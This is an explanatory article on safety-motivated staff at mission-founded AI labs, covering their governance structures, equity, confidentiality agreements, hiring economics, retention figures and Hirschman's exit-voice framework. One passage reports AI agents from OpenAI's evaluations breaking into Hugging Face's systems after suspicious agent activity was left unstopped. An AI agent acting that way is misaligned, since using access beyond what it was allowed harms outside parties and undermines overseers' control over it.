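# Safety-motivated employees at mission-founded AI labs: recruiting asset and internal check

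## Mission-founded AI labs and the people who join them

A mission-founded lab is an AI company whose founding documents name safe or beneficial AI as its purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known examples. The stated purpose helps such a company hire researchers who worry about what advanced AI might do, and it gives them a standard to hold the company to. If they think the company has departed from its purpose, they can object, refuse work, resign or tell outsiders what they have seen. The employee check is the restraint that this possibility puts on the company.

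In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* quotes his charge that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and improves itself. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Outsiders had made the same accusation for years, but Coxon's probably drew so much attention because both companies had hired him and Anthropic had built its identity on responsible development.

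Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger shared his fear but stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Hubinger replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from current models was low, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development.

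### Founding statements and legal forms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. On 11 December 2015, it announced that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders also addressed possible recruits, writing, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." An early mission page described OpenAI's 60 full-time researchers and engineers as dedicated to the mission regardless of opportunities for selfish gain.

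The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is more specific. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty (a duty to put another party's interests first) is to humanity. OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Employees can check the company's conduct against a promise like that much more easily than against a phrase like "benefit humanity".

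By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing and hiring, so it moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called the company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit, which was 100 times the investment for first-round investors. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake, and the paperwork opened with this point in a big purple box.

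OpenAI removed its cap on returns in the restructuring it announced on 28 October 2025, and all shareholders now own ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its stockholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors and held 26% of the stock when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

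State attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring that preserve part of its old mission. In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the foundation's safety committee would have an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, thinks the most important concession is a different one, that directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. It is doubtful whether anyone independent enforces this. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the boards of the foundation and the company as virtually identical, with members who largely defer to the chief executive, Sam Altman. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and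 has no vote on the company's board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

OpenAI's wording has also shifted. OpenAI wrote in its 2016 and 2017 filings, which Fortune (2026) compared with later ones, that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". Its stated mission is now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or of freedom from financial return. That wording already appeared in the Charter, where a pledge to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" directly followed it.

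Anthropic came out of OpenAI. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving, and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI had launched its first commercial product earlier that year. The announcement mentions no quarrel. Altman wished the group well, and Amodei told coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Anthropic followed in 2021. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names Dario and Daniela Amodei among its seven co-founders, along with Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Few employees can leave on that scale. This group took its idea of the mission to a rival of its own, which has recruited ever since as the more safety-minded of the two companies.

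Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation first committed it to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions, up to 2024, replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form gives directors latitude to balance stockholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people whom the company affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike that balance, so a researcher who thinks the company has struck it badly can't take that complaint to court merely as an employee.

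To preserve its purpose, Anthropic added a trust that can elect and remove a majority of the board and whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering, the co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Other employees will receive a special class of stock with no economic value and a vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Staff will therefore have a small formal say in governance, though in that case they would be voting with the founders. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its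 goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, is an AI lab inside Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Many of its researchers care about safety, and some leave over it. Alex Turner, who worked on alignment there for more than two years, announced his resignation in July 2026 after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* cites reports that he had first rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the lab's leadership a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that those commitments don't bind the company. He could appeal to conscience and company policy, but he had no agreement like the one OpenAI's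 staff signed in 2019, which put the mission above everyone's returns.

### Who counts as a safety-motivated employee

A safety-motivated employee is someone who joined or stays at a lab largely to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Job titles are a poor guide to this motive. In 2019 OpenAI sorted its staff into capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy, but someone on a safety team may be there because the problems are interesting, or because the pay is good and the work resembles other machine-learning work. A person who trains the most powerful models may believe that a careful company has to lead the field to influence how the field behaves. OpenAI argued this in its Charter, writing that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities. Dario Amodei helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that made OpenAI well known,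 before he left to found a company with safety as its selling point.

Safety-motivated employees are hard to count because motives are mixed and change over time, and people describe them most fully when they leave, which is when they have most reason to present themselves well. Growth probably also lowers their share of staff. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had 5,300 staff on 30 September 2026, more than five times the roughly 940 it had when 2024 ended. A company hiring at that rate is unlikely to find the same proportion of people who would have come for the mission alone.

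### How the labs pay their staff

Staff at these companies receive a salary and equity, which is a stake in the company. Equity usually comes as stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted, or as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares on a future date. Employees earn both kinds gradually, a process called vesting. Vested equity belongs to the employee, who forfeits any unvested equity on leaving.

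Stock options in the technology industry commonly vest over four years with a one-year cliff, which means that none vest before the end of the first year. Suppose a researcher receives options on 4,800 shares on those terms. If she leaves after eleven months, she keeps nothing. At twelve months 1,200 options vest, followed by 100 each month, so if she leaves after two and a half years she keeps 3,000 and loses 1,800. Their value depends on the gap between the fixed price at which she can buy the shares and the current share price. The average fixed price across Anthropic's outstanding options is $2.89, and in April 2026 the company arranged a sale at $25.91 a share, which makes a typical option worth about $23 before tax. At the end of June 2026, the total gap on Anthropic's outstanding options was $98.2 billion, a little over half of it on vested options.

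Before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its staff held profit participation units instead of stock. These gave them a claim on a share of the company's future profits, subject to the cap. Those who still hold a stake now own the same ordinary stock as everyone else.

Shares in a private company have no public market, so an employee can hold valuable vested equity but have little cash. Employees usually sell some of their equity through a tender offer, a sale whose timing and terms the company sets. Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer covered about 180 million shares, for about $4.66 billion, and was open to selected shareholders, including current and former employees. After a company lists on a stock exchange, employees can sell to anyone, but usually in stages. International Business Times UK reports that the terms of Anthropic's planned listing let eligible holders transfer up to 10% of the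 shares covered by the restrictions on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company's 2026 annual results.

### Three agreements that staff sign

A confidentiality agreement is a contract not to reveal a company's non-public information. It applies whether the employee means to praise the company or attack it, but it does not cover anything the company has already published. Nearly every technology company asks new employees to sign one, with good reason, since model designs and security details are very valuable to competitors.

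A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company, whether or not the criticism reveals confidential information. A former employee who calls a published safety policy weak may have broken the agreement, even if everything they said is true. Companies tend to ask for this promise when employees leave, often in return for money. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put departing employees' vested equity at stake.

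A person who signs a general release of claims gives up the right to sue the company over anything that happened before the signature, such as unpaid wages or an unfair dismissal, and usually receives severance pay in return. The release itself doesn't restrict what the person can say, but it is often in the same document as a non-disparagement clause, so people can sign away their freedom to criticise while thinking mainly about the severance.

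Even an ordinary confidentiality agreement can conflict with safety concerns, because the confidential information may be the very thing an employee is worried about. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says it dismissed them for violating policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out", while the researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning inside the company about possible new designs that could make AI systems more capable and harder to understand. It would be difficult to explain that worry to an outside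 expert in any detail without describing the designs.

### A broken law, a broken promise, or a danger that breaks neither

An employee may have a breach of the law to report. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them if they do not comply with it. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics claim OpenAI violated this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation is unproven, but a state official can investigate it and a court can settle it. Laws that protect whistleblowers deal mostly with reports of legal violations like this.

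Or the company may have broken its own promise. In its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, OpenAI said it would update the document before any of its models reached a "critical" level of capability. It then rated its Astra model as critical for cyberattacks without having made the update, although it had announced in August 2026 that one was coming. A broken promise can embarrass a company in front of its staff, customers and investors, but it is not illegal by itself.

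Whether breaking a safety promise also breaks the law can depend on which document contains the promise. OpenAI wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, and violating that document exposes the company to penalties. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the Frontier Governance Framework largely concerns models used outside the company. An employee who saw OpenAI neglect its safeguards on an internal model might therefore have seen it break a promise without breaking the law.

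A danger is hardest to report when it involves breaking neither a law nor a company promise. If no statute forbids a model design that people can't monitor, and the company never promised to avoid one, a researcher who thinks the design reckless has only an argument to offer, and whoever hears it must be able to judge it or be willing to trust the researcher. Coxon's complaint about the race to superintelligence was mostly of this kind. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own evaluations and advised that stopping it "was not required". The next month, agents from OpenAI's evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone at OpenAI who disagreed with the June advice may also have had no rule to cite and had to rely on their own judgement of the risk.

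## What a safety mission is worth in hiring

A lab has a financial reason to care what its safety-motivated employees think of it. People who believe in an employer's purpose will often work there for less than they could earn elsewhere. If they stop believing in it, they want more money or they leave.

### The economics of motivated workers

Similar jobs pay differently partly because some are more pleasant than others. A hospital pays nurses more for working nights, and a company that lets its scientists publish their research can often pay them less than one that doesn't. Economists call these gaps compensating wage differentials.

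A mission can lower the pay an employer has to offer in the same way. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled employers whose workers share their mission. The employer can't observe how hard someone works, so it offers a bonus, b, if a project succeeds. In the simplest version of the model, success is worth π to the employer, and its probability equals the worker's effort. A worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success. If effort e costs her e²/2, her best choice is an effort of b + θ. The employer then picks the bonus that maximises (π − b)(b + θ), which is:

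b = (π − θ) / 2

Suppose π is 0.8. A worker who is indifferent to the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 50% of the time. This advantage to the employer depends on a good match between what the worker and the employer want. Besley and Ghatak also warn that close matching can make an organisation resist change. At a lab, people who came for safety are likely to resist a turn towards products.

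A researcher considering a lab must also guess whether its mission is real. Let m be what the mission is worth to her in money if it is real, and let p be the probability she gives to that. She accepts the job if:

lab pay + p × m ≥ outside offer

The lab must therefore pay her at least her outside offer minus p × m. Suppose, for illustration, that her outside offer is $1.0 million a year and m is $300,000. If she is 90% confident in the mission, the lab must pay her at least $730,000. If her confidence falls to 50%, it must pay at least $850,000. If 500 employees like her lost the same confidence, the lab would have to pay $60 million more a year, or $1.5 million for each percentage point. Public doubt among staff can hurt a company in this way even if the doubt is mistaken, because applicants and colleagues act on what they believe.

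Losing confidence in a lab's mission raises required pay most for the people who value that mission most. If m is $600,000, the same fall in confidence raises the required pay by $240,000, whereas someone with no interest in the mission asks for nothing extra. If the outside offer comes from another mission-founded lab, the effect depends on the difference in the candidate's confidence in the two labs. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might value a safety mission equally at either. If she loses the same amount of confidence in both, neither has to outbid the other to make up for it.

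The condition treats belief and money as interchangeable, but for some people they aren't. Someone who joined a lab to prevent a catastrophe may refuse to stay at any salary once she thinks the lab is making a catastrophe more likely. Her m has become negative, and a raise can't easily offset that.

### What workers gave up in field experiments

No experiment has randomly varied how much AI researchers believe in a lab's mission. The closest evidence comes from two studies of short online jobs, in which the workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Both tested messages about an employer's good works, which are weaker than a founding mission.

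Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, and kept 434 after removing repeat and careless answers. She offered them a one-minute task of interpreting an image, for up to 30 cents. Before stating the lowest payment they would accept, 342 of them read a message about the hiring company's charitable giving and the other 92 did not. Burbano then drew the payment at random and gave the task only to people who had agreed to that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum.

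Workers who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10). The best workers, those with perfect approval ratings, reacted much more strongly. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than the rest, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

Burbano's other experiment used larger jobs. A real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a freelance marketplace, and told about half the applicants that it wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Among the 79 applicants in the final sample, bids averaged $130.59 without the message and $73.10 with it, which is 44% lower. The gap shrank to $49 when Burbano adjusted for differences between the applicants, and to about $30 when she also removed extreme bids. The start-up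 also promised excellent service to consumers in the same message, which may explain some of the effect.

Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they understood the message. Those who took it as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for about 4 cents less than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that even selfish workers may prefer an employer that behaves well towards others, because they expect it to behave well towards them. If the same holds at AI labs, a lab that breaks a safety promise could lose the trust of staff with no particular interest in safety.

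Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job. They set up a real data-entry company and placed the same short advertisement in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The reply each person received, assigned at random, offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and half of the versions added four sentences saying that the company served some charitable clients at cost. The higher wage raised the application rate by about 32%. The four sentences raised it by 24%, about three-quarters of the effect of the 36% pay rise.

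The message also attracted better workers. Hedblom and colleagues hired randomly selected applicants for ten days and used a statistical model to separate the message's effect on who applied from its effect on how people worked. They estimated that recruits who had seen the message before applying cost about 25% less per unit of output. High wages and good works also reinforced each other, so a company did best by offering both.

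These results make it plausible that a mission lets a lab hire more good people at a given salary, but they don't show how large the effect is. An experiment with 15-cent tasks can't establish that a researcher would give up 11% of a $1 million salary, or $110,000. Researchers who are already rich might give up more for a mission because extra money matters less to them, or they might have outside offers so large that the mission hardly matters. Researchers can also question a lab's current staff for weeks before deciding, while the online workers had only a few sentences to go on.

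Burbano thinks the effect could be larger in lasting jobs, where people's self-image becomes tied to their employer, but she did not test this. She also cites earlier research on scientists, a group closer to the labs' staff, in which the better-qualified ones would give up more pay for the right to publish. In both experiments, the employer gave workers good news about a company they barely knew, whereas staff who lose faith in a lab may have believed in it for years.

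### Who stays and who moves

The most quoted figures on the labs' own staff come from SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm that tracks people's careers and uses the data to help the companies it invests in. It stands to gain from attention to its database, so its figures deserve some caution. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic, than the reverse. SignalFire said some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

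OpenAI's low figure fits the idea that belief matters more than founding documents, since several prominent safety researchers left it in 2024. But Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company, kept 78% of its hires, almost as many as Anthropic. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements, both of which can keep people in a job whatever they think of the mission.

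More recent figures compare arrivals with departures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zeki Data, a British data company, had analyzed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki Data found that Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left in 2025. OODA Loop reported that SignalFire had put the ratio for Anthropic's engineers at only 2.68 that year. Anthropic ranks first in both analyses, but the size of its lead differs so much between them that neither ratio is strong evidence by itself.

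| Company | Hires still there after two years (TechRepublic) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (OODA Loop) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure (Nolan) | Annual growth in those roles (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
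| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) | not given |

Growth explains much of the pattern in these ratios. A lab that starts the year with 100 researchers and loses 10 has to hire 162 people to grow by 152%, as Anthropic did in an average year. That is about 16 hires for each departure. With the same losses, the ratio would be about 11 at OpenAI's growth rate and under 4 at DeepMind's. Zeki found the same order but wider gaps, so Anthropic probably does keep people better. A popular mission may also have helped it grow so fast, but so did its commercial success.

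The ratio of hires to losses can be misleading. Google had the lowest ratio in the table because it was hardly growing, yet SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) lists it among the companies best at keeping top engineers, along with Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Pay, prestige and colleagues

In the summer of 2025 Meta tested the labs' ability to keep their staff by trying to hire leading researchers, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic, for a new superintelligence unit. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself. Sam Altman said that June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If a researcher valued the mission at $300,000 a year, that would be trivial next to such a bonus. Anyone who refused such an offer either valued the mission far more highly or expected to do well enough by staying.

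TechRepublic considered Anthropic's high retention particularly notable because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not willing to match Meta's pay. But SignalFire had published those retention figures before Meta's summer offers, and Anthropic's staff had a financial reason to stay as well as the mission. OODA Loop put the company's value at $170 billion at the time, and its planned listing could value it at around $1.5 trillion. A safety mission did not always keep people. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta that year, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts. High pay did not always keep people either, since several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

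A source told Axios that Amodei worries about new recruits coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. He has reason to, because paying less than rivals can screen out most people who don't care about a lab's purpose. Once its shares could make employees rich, those people will accept offers too, and the company can't easily identify them in an interview. Most recruits also come from ordinary technology companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, found that Anthropic hires most often from Google, Meta and Stripe, and OpenAI from Google, Meta and Apple. This doesn't reveal recruits' motives, but it gives little sign that the two labs draw on a separate pool of idealists.

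Google DeepMind's recent losses show what can happen when researchers feel that their employer's purpose has changed, though DeepMind's purpose was science rather than safety. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Meanwhile, it focused more on Google's products and made publishing harder, delaying some sensitive papers by six months. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and were suddenly asked to build products.

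DeepMind staff also gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Safety wasn't among them. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, but 21% went to Meta, an unlikely choice for someone guided mainly by a safety mission.

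Researchers also move to work with particular colleagues. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. Researchers told Axios that they also cared about access to computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Prestige is particularly hard to separate from mission, because the belief that AI will transform the world makes working on it seem both important and glamorous. One recruiter attributed moves between labs partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world".

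The mission probably matters most when a researcher is choosing between labs that would all make her rich. Pay and growth explain too much of the movement between labs for it to show what researchers think about safety. The labs also can't rely on their ideals alone to recruit people. SignalFire (2026) found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of staff at six leading AI labs, a higher share than at the technology giants.

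### Whether safety-minded people should join

If safety-motivated employees do accept lower pay, they in effect subsidise their employer. In the invented example, 500 people who are 90% confident in the mission save the lab $135 million a year, which it can spend on training more powerful models. Some people who fear advanced AI therefore think nobody who shares their fear should work at a lab.

Part of their case is that capable researchers are scarce and that safety work can also improve products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback largely as safety research. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. It later helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. Researchers can also move between safety and other AI work. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI before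 she co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In 2026, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help improve their successors.

Critics also object that safety-minded staff lend a lab their credibility. Politicians and customers who can't judge a company's safeguards may be reassured that worried experts work there, and so may other worried experts with a job offer from the company. Coxon gave OpenAI and Anthropic this kind of endorsement by working for them, then publicly withdrew it.

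People who defend joining the labs reply that if every cautious researcher refused, the companies would hire less cautious ones, who would then decide how to test a model and when to object to its release. OpenAI's Charter makes a similar argument about whole companies, and Anthropic's founders acted on much the same idea when they built a rival lab, which critics count as another entrant in the race.

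Much of the disagreement is about how easily a lab could replace the person. If it could quickly hire someone equally skilled, her joining hardly speeds up the race, and she may do some good by being more careful than her replacement. If her skills are rare, she might have more influence over safety, but refusing the job would also slow the company more. Refusing also has more effect when many people do it together, because a lab can replace one researcher far more easily than several hundred.

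The kind of work also matters, since testing models for dangerous abilities contributes less directly to the race than making them more capable, though both help the company release products. Neither side can settle the dispute with outside evidence, because no one can observe how a lab would have behaved with different staff. But the case for joining depends on the cautious recruit behaving differently from the person who would otherwise have the job. If she does the same work and raises no more objections, the company gets her talent and reputation without becoming safer.

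## Why employees could act as a check, and where the argument can fail

The claim that a cautious recruit can make her lab safer rests on five premises:

1. Employees see things that outsiders can't.
2. Some of them care enough to bear a cost for acting on what they see.
3. Losing or angering them hurts the company.
4. Outsiders can interpret what they do.
5. The resulting pressure changes how the company behaves.

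The check fails if any of these is false. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding in a given case, all five would hold about a third of the time.

### What employees see, and whether they act

Companies keep most of what they know about their AI systems private. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* proposes whistleblower protection as one way to narrow this gap between what the industry knows and what the public knows. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who in 2018 described how Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy he had worked for, harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. He risked legal liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements, and several federal inquiries followed his disclosures.

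The gap may be wider at an AI lab, because a model can acquire abilities nobody intended. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that dangerous abilities can go undetected and thinks even a lab's board may need help understanding the current level of risk. A researcher who tests a model may be one of very few people who know that the tests went badly or ended early.

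But most employees see only a small part of the company. The person who ran a test may not know what executives did with the result, and a lab worried about leaks can restrict information further. If the tests miss a danger, nobody sees it. Still, an employee can tell when her manager has overruled her or cut an evaluation short, and colleagues can learn more by sharing what they know.

Speaking about a problem can cost a person her job, her equity and her influence, while the benefit goes to everyone. Each witness would therefore prefer someone else to speak. Suppose a warning is worth v to each of n witnesses, no matter who gives it, and giving it costs c. If they all reason alike, each speaks just often enough that v times the probability of silence from all the others equals c. The probability that nobody speaks at all is then:

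P(silence) = (c / v)^(n / (n − 1))

If the downside of speaking is half the value of the warning, the chance that everyone stays silent is 25% with two witnesses and 46% with ten. Extra witnesses make a warning less likely because each has more people to leave it to.

This calculation assumes that people care only about whether someone gives the warning. An employee who joined a lab for its mission may feel obliged to speak herself, whatever her colleagues do. If so, a warning becomes more likely as more such employees know of the problem. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of speaking regardless of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87%, so the argument can hold even if only a few employees would speak.

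### Whether the company feels it and changes

In the pay example, a loss of confidence among 500 employees cost their lab $60 million a year. But managers might be glad to lose their critics. A safety researcher's departure may not delay any product, and a lab that hires thousands of people a year can replace her with someone who complains less. Her departure hurts the company more if it changes the minds of employees who stay or candidates who haven't yet chosen a lab, especially engineers who train its most valuable models. Employees have much less power if only the safety team cares about safety.

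Outsiders may also misread a departure. Lowenstein (2025) compares a diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked with one who stops coming. The complaint is clear, but the restaurant can't tell whether the hamburger drove the other customer away. AI researchers also leave for money, to start companies or because they are exhausted. People who share a fear may choose differently, as Hubinger and Coxon did. Publishing the reasons for leaving removes much of this ambiguity, though readers still have to decide how much to believe them.

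Finally, a company under pressure may change only what it publishes. Managers can reword a policy, limit who sees test results and hire people less inclined to object, which makes the next warning less likely. But employees can reach people with power over those managers, such as directors and regulators. Schuett proposes an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that would tell the board whether the lab's risk management works and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett warns that senior management can capture such a team.

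Employees might have much of their effect before anyone speaks out, because a manager who expects exposure may decide against a reckless release. If breaking a safety promise would gain a company $50 million and exposure would cost it $400 million, a 15% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the gain. Nobody resigns or writes a letter when deterrence works, so its effect is hard to prove and easy to exaggerate.

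### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of how people respond to a declining organisation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A firm's customers, or the members of a party or club, can leave, or they can stay and complain. Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and he thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit.

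The economist Albert Hirschman asked why the Nigerian railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them over long distances. The shippers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to lorries, so the railways lost the customers who would have complained loudest. Losing revenue put little pressure on them either, because the government covered their deficits. A lab could end up in a similar position if rivals hired the researchers most worried about safety while investors kept funding it.

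Speaking up takes time and effort and may achieve nothing, so people who can easily leave tend to do so. But managers take a complaint more seriously when they believe the person might leave, which is why Hirschman did not conclude that organisations should stop people from leaving. A critic therefore has the most influence when she can leave but doesn't do so at once.

Loyalty can produce that delay. Hirschman used the word for an attachment that makes someone reluctant to leave even when a better alternative exists. Lowenstein quotes his line that "loyalty holds exit at bay". A loyal member who stays has time to argue, and a reason to, because she wants the organisation to recover. But if everyone knows she will never leave, she can no longer make managers listen by threatening to go.

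Barry (1974), in a *Review Article* on the book, criticised its internal logic, arguing in part that exit and voice are not really alternatives, because people choose separately whether to stay or leave and whether to speak or keep quiet. A public resignation combines leaving with speaking. Someone can also leave silently, which a company with something to hide would probably prefer.

An AI researcher who is worried about safety can leave her lab unusually easily, because rival labs want her skills and one of them may seem to share her values. This makes her threat to leave credible, but she may also be tempted to leave without first arguing for change.

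Her move may also change how cautious people are distributed among companies. Suppose ten cautious researchers leave the least careful lab for the most careful one. The industry employs as many cautious people as before, but the danger may have grown if a catastrophe is most likely to come from the least careful lab. The same move could reduce the danger if the careful lab uses its new staff to set standards that others copy. So a researcher who changes labs for safety reasons has to consider the effect on both labs.

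### When the most worried leave first

Selective departure means the people who leave an organisation differ systematically from those who stay. If the most worried researchers leave a lab first, the remaining staff will object less even though nobody has changed their mind.

Suppose a lab has 100 employees. Ten are very worried, and each has a 30% chance of objecting to a given reckless decision. The other 90 each have a 1% chance. On average, such a decision draws 3.9 objections. If eight of the worried employees leave and the lab replaces them with people like the majority, the average falls by about 60%, to about 1.6.

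Managers might think the quiet meant they had fixed the problem. An outsider who surveyed the staff before and after the departures could make the same mistake, because the average employee would now be more confident in the company.

Selective departure gives a worried researcher a reason to stay. Lowenstein points out that people can raise objections repeatedly while they stay, but not after they leave. This is only partly true for an AI researcher, who can still criticise the company from outside but loses access to test results and to the meetings where colleagues discuss them. If she stays, she can argue about each new release and still resign later.

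She also can't escape the consequences of a dangerous AI system by changing employers. Hirschman saw that when an organisation's actions continue to affect people after they leave, they can have good reason to stay and fight. But he also saw that this reasoning can trap them. The worse the organisation becomes, the more harm a member thinks she can prevent by staying, so she treats evidence that she should leave as a reason to stay.

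Hirschman's example was the officials who opposed the Vietnam War from within President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as dissenters, which let the administration feel it had heard the other side, while the dissenters' objections became predictable and easy to discount. A safety researcher whom everyone expects to object could end up in the same role.

The case for staying is therefore strongest for a researcher who can name a test that her lab added or a release that it delayed because of her. If she can't name anything after several years, she should doubt that she is influencing the lab's decisions. Deciding in advance what would make her resign can protect her a little, since it is easy to loosen that standard each time the company comes close to violating it.

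### What a warning or a silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an employee's speech or silence should change an outsider's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if there is a problem) / P(evidence if there is not)

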